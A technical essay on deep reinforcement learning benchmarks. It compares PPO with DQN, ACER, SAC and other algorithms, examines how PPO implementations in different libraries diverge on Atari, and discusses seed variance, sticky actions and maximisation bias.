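| Scoring rule | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
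| Average over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO wins when scores are averaged over all of training, which favors fast learning, but ACER wins on the last 100 episodes, which show how good the agent became. Schulman and colleagues describe PPO as similar to ACER on Atari but much simpler, which is a fair summary.

Win counts also don't show how large the margins were. PPO finished with 9,929 points to ACER's 50 in Kangaroo and 5,009 to 29 in Zaxxon, while one of ACER's largest leads was 37,802 to 2,933 in Gopher. In Pong, PPO and ACER both scored 20.7, and in Venture all three algorithms scored 0.0. Only one of these two games was counted as a tie, so one of ACER's 28 wins came from a margin too small to show in the published scores.

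The comparison did not include DQN. DQN's scores from its 2015 test were higher than PPO's in Breakout (401 to 275) and lower in Enduro (302 to 758). These scores are only roughly comparable, because DQN trained on five times as many frames and its scores come from the best policy seen in training.

### Current scores

A2C and ACER are now old algorithms, and the 2017 results mainly explain how PPO became popular. *SLM-Lab Benchmarks*, the public results tables of an open-source library, gives more recent scores for PPO and A2C on 58 Atari games, from January and February 2026, with four seeds each. PPO scores higher in 47 games. That count is inflated a little because the table shows PPO's best result from up to three values of $\lambda$, while A2C had one setting. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.95 throughout, PPO would still score higher in 43.

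The choice of $\lambda$ can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 0.70 raised PPO's score in Breakout from 191 to 327, while A2C scored 273. In Robotank, the same change cut its score from 20 to under 3.

SLM Lab skipped five games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, because exploration in them is so hard. The table therefore leaves out the games where PPO would probably do worst. A newer table, SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark*, adds soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a replay buffer. SAC usually scores lower than PPO there, but it trained on only a fifth as many frames.

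Robot simulations show PPO's weak spots more clearly. SLM Lab's *Playground Benchmark* ran PPO on 54 tasks in March 2026, with 2,048 simulated copies in parallel and 100 million steps per run. On the 25 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, scores ranged from near zero to near the maximum of 1,000.

| Task | PPO's score |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart (sparse reward) | 995 |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm (easy) | 955 |
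| Walk on two legs in a plane | 945 |
| Run as HalfCheetah | 883 |
| Swing a pole up and balance it (sparse reward) | 522 |
| Stand up as a humanoid | 115 |
| Walk as a humanoid | 47 |
| Hop on one leg | 22 |
| Run as a humanoid | 19 |

The humanoid has many more joints than the other bodies, which makes useful movements harder to find by chance. This can't fully explain the scores, because the hopper has only four motors. The scores also come from one codebase with particular settings, and PPO controls humanoid robots well in other projects.

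### Robots and parallel simulators

PPO is most firmly established today in robotics, where engineers train a policy in simulation and then transfer it to a real machine. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for this work and note that widely used training frameworks often support no other algorithm. PPO is therefore popular partly because it is convenient.

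The main technical reason is that graphics processors can now simulate thousands of robots at once. PPO needs fresh data after every round, which is a serious drawback only when data are hard to collect. The template in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) is typical. It runs 4,096 copies of a robot for 24 steps each, less than half a second of simulated time, and collects 98,304 transitions per round. PPO makes 20 updates with these transitions and then discards them.

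In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it, on 18 control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time. PPO ran 2,048 environments at once, while the other two ran one each. The result supports the usual practice of running PPO on many environments in parallel, but it doesn't show whether PPO would still be faster if SAC and TD-MPC2 had the same number.

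Several teams have since trained replay-based algorithms in those simulators, with mixed results. Seo and colleagues used two such algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, to train humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card. Both learned much faster than PPO. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that their version of SAC performed about as well as PPO on four-legged robots and simple grippers, and clearly better on humanoids and robot hands. Their humanoid learned to climb real stairs after about 4 hours of training, compared with nearly 20 for PPO.

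Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman (2026) got the opposite ranking in *QTOP*, where they trained a humanoid to copy recorded human movements. With 200 GPU hours for each algorithm, PPO's average position error on unseen movements was 46 mm, compared with 55 mm for SAC and 69 mm for FastTD3. Their modification of PPO reduced the error to 42 mm.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. Both teams tested motion copying, but Seo and colleagues used a few movements, such as a dance, while Peschl and colleagues trained one policy on a large collection. The winner in each study was also the algorithm that the team favoured. Peschl and colleagues tried to be fair to FastTD3 by giving an AI agent 100 training runs to tune it, but they used only two seeds per algorithm and did not test FlashSAC. On this evidence, PPO is still a serious competitor for robot control, and a new algorithm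 that beats it on humanoids may be no better than FlashSAC.

Adding more simulators eventually stops helping PPO. If a policy has already mastered half of its training tasks and can't yet make progress on most of the others, extra simulators mostly repeat experience it can't learn from. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reduces this waste by choosing tasks on which the policy is currently improving.

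### Language models

PPO also trains language models. The model is the policy, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward is usually a score for the finished answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that large updates can lead the language model to text that the reward model scores unreliably, after which the language model may produce only garbage. The critic also adds a lot of memory and computation, since it is often about as large as the language model. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. A later variant, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. Peschl and colleagues tried a version of GRPO on their humanoid, but it took too much computation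 because it needed complete 500-step episodes.

### PPO and DQN side by side

| | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data reuse | Draws each transition about eight times on average, long after the policy has changed | Makes 3 to 10 passes over a fresh batch, then discards it |
| Type of action | A short list of separate actions | Separate actions or continuous ones such as torques |
| Exploration | Takes a uniformly random action with a fixed probability | Samples from its own policy, sometimes with an entropy bonus |
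| Memory for Atari screens | About 7 GB for a million transitions | About 7 MB for a batch of 1,024 |

The memory figures assume that the program stores each 84 × 84 screen once, at one byte per pixel. The need for a replay buffer also affects which algorithm researchers choose. In *A Reinforcement Learning Based Universal Sequence Design for Polar Codes*, Ho, Fazeli and colleagues (2026) used PPO to design error-correcting codes for mobile networks, partly because it needs no buffer and trains more stably. The earlier method that inspired theirs used deep Q-learning and required too much computation to train for long codes.

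Speed can also decide the choice between PPO and DQN. SLM Lab left a DQN variant out of its Atari table because the variant processed 230 frames per second, compared with 1,500 for PPO. DQN's reuse of old data should be more valuable when new data is harder to collect, such as on a physical robot. PPO and DQN had similar scores in the 2025 comparison on 56 Atari games.

Exploration is the only row of the table where PPO and DQN differ less than they appear to. PPO's randomness depends on the state and shrinks as the policy becomes more certain, whereas DQN's is the same in every state. But neither algorithm plans its exploration, so in the 21-square corridor, an untrained PPO policy that gives both actions equal probability is as unlikely as DQN to reach the reward.

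## Five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games

A researcher who reports beating PPO has beaten one implementation of it. Other implementations may perform differently, but researchers often treat them as equivalent. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that replaced an algorithm's original code with another implementation, or switched between implementations, as though this made no difference.

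To test the assumption, they compared five implementations of PPO: OpenAI's original in its Baselines library and those in RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL. They chose PPO over DQN because DQN's large replay buffer meant their servers could run only two copies of it at once, compared with eight of PPO.

### The experiment

Hundal and colleagues trained five agents with each implementation on each of 56 Atari games, 1,400 runs in total. The study took about 10,000 GPU hours. They gave every implementation the same hyperparameters, close to OpenAI's. A GitHub issue by hexonfox (2024), *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation*, lists the settings and reports the same results. Each run lasted ten million steps, and the games did not repeat actions at random. Each agent's score was its human-normalised average over the last 100 training episodes.

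Software engineers call this method differential testing. They give the same input to several programs that should do the same thing and look for differences in the output. PPO's results vary even between runs of the same implementation, so Hundal and colleagues needed statistics to distinguish real differences between implementations from chance.

### Profiles, pairs and resampling

They took their main tools from Agarwal and colleagues. The two hypothetical algorithms from the first section illustrate how these tools work. Algorithm A had human-normalised scores of 4.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while algorithm B scored 1.1 every time.

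A performance profile gives the share of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, the share is 20% for A and 100% for B. At $\tau = 2$, it is still 20% for A but 0% for B. The profile therefore shows that A usually scores lower than B but occasionally scores much higher.

The probability of improvement compares every run of one algorithm with every run of the other. For $N$ runs each on one game, it is

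$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(x_i, y_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if $x_i$ is higher, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A wins 5 of its 25 comparisons with B, so the probability is 20%, even though A has the higher mean. With several games, researchers average the probabilities. The size of a win makes no difference.

The bootstrap gives both measures a margin of error. It draws five scores at random from A's five, with replacement, and computes their mean. One draw might be 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.36, and another might include the 4.5 twice. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the means run from about 0.3 to 2.9. Five runs are therefore too few to tell whether A's true average is above the human tester's.

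The stratified bootstrap resamples runs separately within each game and then combines the games, so every game keeps its weight. With 56 games, each implementation contributes 280 runs, which gives a much narrower interval for overall performance but doesn't make the result for any single game more precise.

Hundal and colleagues called one implementation better than another only if the interval for the probability of improvement excluded 50% and extended above 75%.

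### Three high scores and two low ones

Half of the PPO runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above the human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou. None of the first three implementations was better than another overall, but all three were better than RLlib and Tianshou.

| Game | Baselines | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Tianshou | RLlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
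| Pong | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.8 | −19.9 |
| Boxing | 93.9 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | 407 | 418 | 411 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Star Gunner | 39,900 | 38,492 | 43,477 | 20.6 | 1,091 |
| Private Eye | 93 | 56 | 265 | 0.8 | 51 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These scores probably make Tianshou's agents look much worse than they were. Their scores match the top three in Pong and Boxing, where each point is worth 1, and fall far behind in games with larger rewards. We would expect this if the program recorded the clipped rewards used for training instead of the real score. Breakout fits too, if the program also counted each life as a separate episode. A score of 418 takes roughly 100 bricks, or about 20 for each of the player's five lives. Tianshou's developers traced the problem to a misleading code example in their repository, which is consistent with this explanation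 but doesn't confirm it.

RLlib's agents did fail, since a score of −19.9 in Pong means losing almost every point. The forum post *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, which has the same settings and includes the full training script, contains a possible cause. The script sets RLlib's value-clipping parameter to 0.1 to match the other libraries. In OpenAI's code, this parameter limits how far the critic's estimate can move from its previous value. A forum reply to Benedikt_Schesch in *Ray RLLIB PPO does not solve very simple problem* says that in RLlib it caps the critic's loss, which is the squared error. With a cap of 0.1, an error above about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) produces no gradient, so the critic learns nothing from that state. Ray, the project that includes RLlib, warns in its documentation that the setting is sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

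Nobody has confirmed this explanation. An earlier post, *PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*, describes a run without the cap that still scored under 100 in Alien, where Stable Baselines3 scored over 1,000. But that script seems to record clipped rewards, so the low score may not mean that the agent played badly.

Both libraries had earlier reported far better results. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists published Breakout scores of about 400 for Tianshou and 201 for RLlib, although RLlib's score took 25 million steps. The large gap in the 2025 study is therefore weak evidence that these libraries contain worse versions of PPO. It does show that a careful team can follow a library's own examples, match every hyperparameter by name and still get a useless baseline.

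### Nine games where the good implementations differed

The top three implementations had significantly different mean scores in nine games. Hundal and colleagues looked for the cause by reading the code, then removing one difference at a time and retraining.

One difference was the maximum length of an episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped a game after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while Baselines used an older version of the Atari software with a higher limit. Giving Baselines the same limit removed the significant differences in three games.

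| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, original limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |

Scores in Atlantis grow with playing time, so the longer limit had made Baselines appear more than twice as good. In the two sports games, the longer limit lowered the score, perhaps because a losing agent had more time to concede points.

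The libraries also clip large gradients with different functions, and Baselines can average gradients across several processes. But the discrepancies remained when the team switched off either clipping or averaging.

The differences in six games remained unexplained. The largest was in Chopper Command, where Baselines scored 914 even with the new limit, compared with 5,519 for Stable Baselines3 and 6,057 for CleanRL. Some of the other five may be due to chance, because the team ran a separate test for each of the 56 games at the 5% level, and luck alone would produce about three significant results. Under the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% by 56, only four of the original nine differences would be significant, and after the fix only the one in Chopper Command would be.

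The tests can also miss real differences, because each had only five runs per implementation. In Kangaroo, Stable Baselines3 averaged 8,087 and the other two averaged about 4,500, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to two more differences, in value clipping and the handling of time limits. When a time limit cuts off a game, the agent could still have earned more, so the update target should include the estimated value of the next state. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an estimated next-state value of 50, the correct target is 50.5, but a program that treats the cut-off as a real ending uses 1. Rawat considers the handling of time limits the most consequential implementation detail. It probably matters less in Atari, where few games reach the 30-minute limit, than in MuJoCo tasks with a limit of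 1,000 steps.

OpenAI's code makes this mistake. Stable Baselines3 corrects it and CleanRL keeps it, so the more correct program is the less faithful copy.

All five implementations failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The best average in Private Eye was 265 points, compared with almost 70,000 for the human tester. Since even the three good implementations failed, the cause is more likely PPO's random exploration than a coding error. A theory that predicts failure in these two games therefore gets some support whichever codebase its proponents use. Testing a theory about Chopper Command would require more care in choosing the codebase.

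### DQN and a third algorithm

Before the main study, Hundal and colleagues ran a pilot with five DQN implementations on three games. Their reference was the version in Google's Dopamine library, which DQN's creators had recommended as an accurate alternative to the original. Most of the others scored lower or varied widely between runs.

They found two differences between Dopamine and Stable Baselines3. Before the agent has seen four frames of an episode, Dopamine fills in the missing frames with zeros, while Stable Baselines3 repeats a frame. Stable Baselines3 also starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, whereas Dopamine waits. The second difference could explain why the two learning curves rise at different rates.

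The team also repeated part of a 2017 study of DDPG, a replay-based algorithm for continuous actions, using the Stable Baselines3 implementation. The 2017 study had recommended settings for HalfCheetah.

| Setting | Best value in 2017 | Result with the other implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers | 400 and 300 units | No better than 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | No rescaling | No clear winner |
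| Batch size | 128 | 128 |

Two of the three conclusions did not hold. Hundal and colleagues compared their new runs with the published results and didn't rerun the original code, so this doesn't prove that the implementation was responsible. With so few seeds, the original winners could have won by chance.

### How a few seeds mislead

Suppose an algorithm either learns a task and scores 2, or gets stuck and scores 0, with equal probability. A researcher tests two identical copies of it, labelled "new" and "baseline". With three seeds each, their mean scores have a 22% chance of differing by at least 1.2 points. The chance is 11% with five seeds each and below 0.1% with 20.

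*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks. On some tasks PPO's scores formed a single symmetrical peak, but on others they were lopsided or had two peaks. In those cases the mean, which papers often report with its standard error, can be a score that hardly any run achieves.

PPO runs with the same seed can still differ. In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), which trains PPO to manage an investment portfolio, repeated runs with one seed on one device produced excess returns from −83% to +307%, covering 70% of the range across 100 different seeds. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. This can alter an action, which changes the data for every later update.

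### Earlier warnings

Researchers had known about these problems for years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly on a standard test ($p = 0.0016$). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper it reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had its authors' own papers.

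Three implementations of TRPO also scored differently on HalfCheetah with the same settings. TRPO's original code scored 1,939, a library called rllab scored 834, and OpenAI's Baselines scored 205. PPO scored 2,201, which is 14% more than TRPO's original code and almost eleven times as much as the Baselines version. PPO's creators had used the Baselines implementation of TRPO, the lowest-scoring of the three, in their 2017 comparison.

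In 2020, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* examined what made PPO better than TRPO. OpenAI's PPO code contains nine additions that the 2017 paper barely mentions or omits, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and gradually lowering the learning rate. The 2020 paper tested both algorithms with and without such additions, using at least 80 trained agents for each figure.

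| Algorithm | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

By the paper's measure, the additions mattered two to four times as much as the choice of algorithm. PPO with the additions but without its clipped objective scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831. Clipping therefore seems to help on Walker2d but makes little difference on the other two tasks.

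*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) extended this work to more than 250,000 experiments on five control tasks. It found that performance depends surprisingly strongly on the distribution of actions before any training. Even OpenAI's own code produced different scores as it was revised. Its Breakout score was 275 in the 2017 paper, 114 after a revision in 2018 and 409 with the final version of 2020, according to figures that ICLR Blog Track collected.

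Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that published rankings of algorithms might not hold after accounting for statistical uncertainty. On the short version of the Atari benchmark, a reliable median score required 50 to 100 runs per game. They also found that DQN's scores with Adam, a newer optimiser, overlapped substantially with those of C51, a later algorithm that researchers considered much better than DQN.

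Language-model training now has the same problem. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that default settings differ without warning between the popular libraries TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. It also cites a case in which correcting only how the training loss is averaged gave a score 7.3 points higher than a comparable model's on a mathematics competition.

### What makes a baseline usable

Giving every algorithm the same settings is not always fair. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, PPO's score on HalfCheetah fell from 2,201 to −1,180, while DDPG's rose from 4,198 to 5,579. A researcher who used the larger network for both would conclude that PPO can't learn the task.

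Unequal tuning can also make an algorithm look better than PPO when it isn't. If a team tries 20 settings for its own algorithm and only one for PPO, the best of the 20 scores is partly luck, like the best of DQN's 50 test scores. Retesting with new seeds removes the luck, but if the settings matter, PPO remains at a disadvantage until the team tries a similar number of settings for it.

A reader can judge a PPO or DQN baseline only if the paper states:

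- the codebase, its exact version and any changes to it;
- the version of the environment, the time limit, what happens when the agent reaches it, and any random repeats of actions;
- whether the scores are raw or clipped, and whether an episode is a whole game or one life;
- every hyperparameter, and how many settings the researchers tried for each algorithm;
- the number of runs, the score of each one, and the point in training at which the researchers measured it.

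The researchers should also run the baseline on a task with a published score before using it elsewhere. If it scores 1.9 in Breakout, where the same library was previously reported to score 201, they should stop and look for the error.

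## Atari games made unpredictable by sticky actions

Even a correctly implemented agent with a high Atari score may not have learned to play the game. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment starts each game in the same state, so the same joystick moves always produce exactly the same game. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent is reacting to the screen or replaying a memorised sequence of moves.

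Neural networks can memorise too. Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which Hausknecht and Stone evolved networks to play 61 games. Those evolved in deterministic games did much worse once the games became slightly random. Those evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the changes.

### The Brute

To show how far memorisation can go, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, an algorithm with no neural network and no ability to generalise. It stores all the games it has played as a branching tree, in which each node represents every action and screen since the start of the game. Two routes to the same screen end at separate nodes, so the Brute can't use what it learned on one when it takes the other.

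After each game, the Brute works backwards from the end and updates the value of every action along the route. In a deterministic game, the update is

$$\hat{q}(h,a) = r + \max_{b}\,\hat{q}(h',b),$$

where $h$ is the history before action $a$, $r$ is the reward and $h'$ is the history afterwards. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the maximum picks the best continuation found so far. One try is enough to learn what an action does, because it will do the same thing every time.

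In the next game, the Brute follows its best route and occasionally takes a random action. If its best route earns 300 points, a changed route that earns 350 replaces it, while one that earns only 250 is discarded. In an earlier comparison under different rules, this search outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a way to tell memorisation from skill. On every frame, the game has a fixed chance of repeating the last action instead of carrying out the new one:

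$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses, $A_t$ is the action the game executes, and $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, usually 0.25. According to *Environment Specifications*, in the Farama Foundation's official documentation for the Arcade Learning Environment, this was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag.

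A repeat matters only when the agent chooses a different action. The old action then continues for exactly $k$ more frames with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$, so the average delay is $\varsigma/(1-\varsigma)$ frames. With $\varsigma = 0.25$, that is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds.

An agent that watches the screen can usually correct for such a small delay, but an agent that replays a memorised list of actions can't. If the list contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about one in 315. A late action often takes the Brute to a screen it has not recorded at that point in the game, so it reaches a new node with no stored values and has to search from there.

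### Why not random starts or delays?

Mnih and colleagues tried to discourage memorisation in 2015 by starting each test game with a random number of no-ops, steps on which the agent does nothing. But the game is still deterministic after the no-ops, so an algorithm like the Brute can memorise a route for each starting point. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, no-ops make no difference. Starting from positions in a human player's games has the same basic weakness.

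Random delays affect the whole game, but they can hurt an agent that plays well. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off the edge. A careful agent can release the joystick before it lands on an edge cube. With sticky actions, the old move has only a 0.4% chance ($0.25^4$) of continuing for four or more extra frames, so the agent is usually safe. With a random delay, the game keeps executing the old move until the delay ends, even after the agent lets go. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is also risky, because one wrong hop can lose a life.

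### The test on five games

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and Sarsa on five games, with and without sticky actions. Each run lasted 50 million frames, and its score was the average over the last 100 training episodes. They ran the Brute and Sarsa 24 times per setting and DQN five times.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
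| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. Sticky actions cut its scores in these two games by 96% and 90%, and DQN then scored far higher than the Brute in all five games.

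DQN's largest loss was 11%, in Asterix. Its scores varied enough between runs that this could be chance, but five runs are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. Sarsa lost 19% in Space Invaders, which is much too large to be chance with 24 runs per setting. Either Sarsa had been exploiting the determinism a little, or sticky actions made the game slightly harder, which Machado and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

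DQN's scores in these five games evidently didn't depend on replaying memorised moves. A more direct test would have added sticky actions to agents that had already learned in deterministic games, but Machado and colleagues trained new agents with sticky actions instead. Even in the deterministic games, though, DQN took 1% of its actions at random, or about 36 in a full five-minute game, which would have been enough to ruin a memorised sequence of moves.

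Machado et al. (2018) also ran DQN and Sarsa with sticky actions on 60 games and compared the results with published scores. They report lower scores only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. This list may include only games where both algorithms did worse, because DQN's score in Video Pinball also fell, from the 42,684 published in 2015 to 15,399 with sticky actions.

The drop in Breakout was even larger, from 401 to 35, but sticky actions were only one of several changes. The 2015 score came from the best policy seen in training, while the new one came from the end of training. DQN had reached 75 after 50 million frames and then got worse, a decline that reporting the best policy's score would have hidden.

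### DQN and Rainbow in Dopamine

A benchmark also needs to rank algorithms reliably. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) used Google's library of the same name to compare DQN and a simplified Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, although Rainbow's rose in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN in both settings, so its lead can't have come only from exploiting determinism.

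Rankings did change when Castro and colleagues changed several settings at once. In Seaquest, C51 was far ahead of DQN, Rainbow and IQN under the settings from the algorithms' original papers, which didn't include sticky actions. IQN was ahead under Dopamine's default settings, which do include them. The default settings also differ in when training episodes end and how often some of the agents update their target networks, so the result doesn't show how much sticky actions contributed.

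Neither Machado and colleagues nor Castro and colleagues tested PPO. PPO is unlikely to replay an exact sequence of actions during training, because it draws each action at random from its policy. It could still do so once the policy gave nearly all the probability to a single action at every step.

### Why else scores can fall

An agent may score lower with sticky actions for reasons other than memorisation. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) repeated its main experiments with sticky actions and found slightly lower mean scores. Its agent explores with the help of a network that learns to predict which action the agent took. With sticky actions, the recorded action sometimes differs from the one the game executed, so some of the network's training data are wrong. The paper suggests this caused the drop.

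Sticky actions matter much more in games that require long, precise sequences of actions. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that works in two stages. It first explores without sticky actions, saving the state of the game at promising points, returning to them directly and trying random actions from there. This produces memorised routes, much like the Brute's. In the second stage, it uses these routes as demonstrations to train a neural network that can play with sticky actions.

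In Montezuma's Revenge, the memorised routes earned 24,758 points on average, and the trained networks earned 43,791 even with sticky actions. But in Gravitar, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588. Some earlier algorithms had scored points in Pitfall!, but only without sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that uses PPO to learn how to return to promising states. In early tests of that version on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, removing sticky actions made the problem much easier. DQN's steady score in Space Invaders is therefore a poor basis for predicting how sticky actions affect scores in hard exploration games.

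### What sticky actions leave untested

An agent can cope with sticky actions and still rely on accidental features of a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested DQN, PPO and several other agents on modified, mostly simpler versions of 17 games. All the agents had been trained with a repeat probability of 0.25, and every type scored significantly lower on the modified versions. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. They play worse when the opponent behaves differently, even if the change makes the game easier for a person.

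Sticky actions are also a mild form of randomness. They slightly shift the timing of a move but don't randomize its reward. Environments where the same move can win or lose by chance are a different test, and DQN may overestimate the value of its actions in them.

Average scores don't show how close an agent is to the best possible play either. Measuring that requires environments with a known optimum.

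### Which setting researchers use now

Sticky actions are common but not universal. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* describes two standard versions of each Atari game. The newer one, v5, repeats the previous action with a probability of 0.25. The other, NoFrameskip-v4, doesn't repeat actions by default. According to the documentation, NoFrameskip-v4 is the most popular version and repeats can lower scores, so researchers should check the setting before they compare results.

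The use of sticky actions can vary even within a single study. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used them in some runs of Pong and Freeway but not in others. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) trained PPO on three games and also used sticky actions in only some runs.

An environment's name isn't enough to tell whether sticky actions were used. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) compared a tree-search method with PPO on 57 games with sticky actions, but its results list the games under their NoFrameskip-v4 names. Those environments don't have sticky actions by default, so the sticky actions must have been added.

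The same repeat probability of 0.25 can have different effects. An agent usually holds each action for four frames. If a program applies this probability once per action instead of once per frame, each repeat lasts four frames, and the average delay rises from a third of a frame to one and a third frames. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) used the standard v5 setting but held each action for 16 frames. The average delay was therefore only about 2% of the action's duration, compared with 8% in the usual setup, which makes the same stickiness a weaker test.

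## How random rewards and outcomes mislead DQN and PPO

In many problems outside video games, the reward itself depends on chance, which sticky actions don't reproduce. A shop can order a sensible amount of stock and still lose money because few customers come in that day. When rewards are random in this way, DQN tends to overestimate actions whose value is uncertain, and PPO credits or blames actions for results that were due to luck.

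### The largest of several noisy estimates

DQN's update target contains a maximum over the estimated values of the next actions. Suppose there are ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every estimate is correct on average, but their maximum is not. It is above 0 unless all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 times. Its average is

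$$\int x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Statisticians call this error maximisation bias. It can't be negative as long as the individual estimates are right on average. The maximum is always at least as large as the estimate for the best action, so its average is at least the best action's true value.

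The bias grows slowly with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to 1.82 for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. It is also proportional to the size of the errors. If each estimate is an average of $N$ random rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, its error has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so 100 samples of each action reduce the bias from 1.54 to 0.154. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved that the bias of Q-learning in a simple task with $k$ equally good actions is at least

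$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\pi \ln 2}} \cdot \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Halving this bound therefore takes four times as much data.

Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that Q-learning can overestimate action values even in deterministic problems, because a network's estimates are never exact while it is learning. Maximisation bias can therefore lower an Atari score even when the game has no randomness.

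### How the error spreads

The inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the previous action, and the estimate for that action then enters another maximum. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions and all rewards are 0, so every true value is 0. Suppose also that each estimate's error is the bias in its target plus independent standard normal noise. At the last decision of an episode, the maximum is 1.54 too high on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the targets one decision earlier are $0.99 \times 1.54 = 1.52$ too high, and taking the maximum there raises the error to 3.06. At the tenth decision from the end the error is 14.7, and early in a very long episode it approaches 154.

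This is close to a worst case. The bias is small when one action is clearly better than the rest, because the others seldom have the highest estimate.

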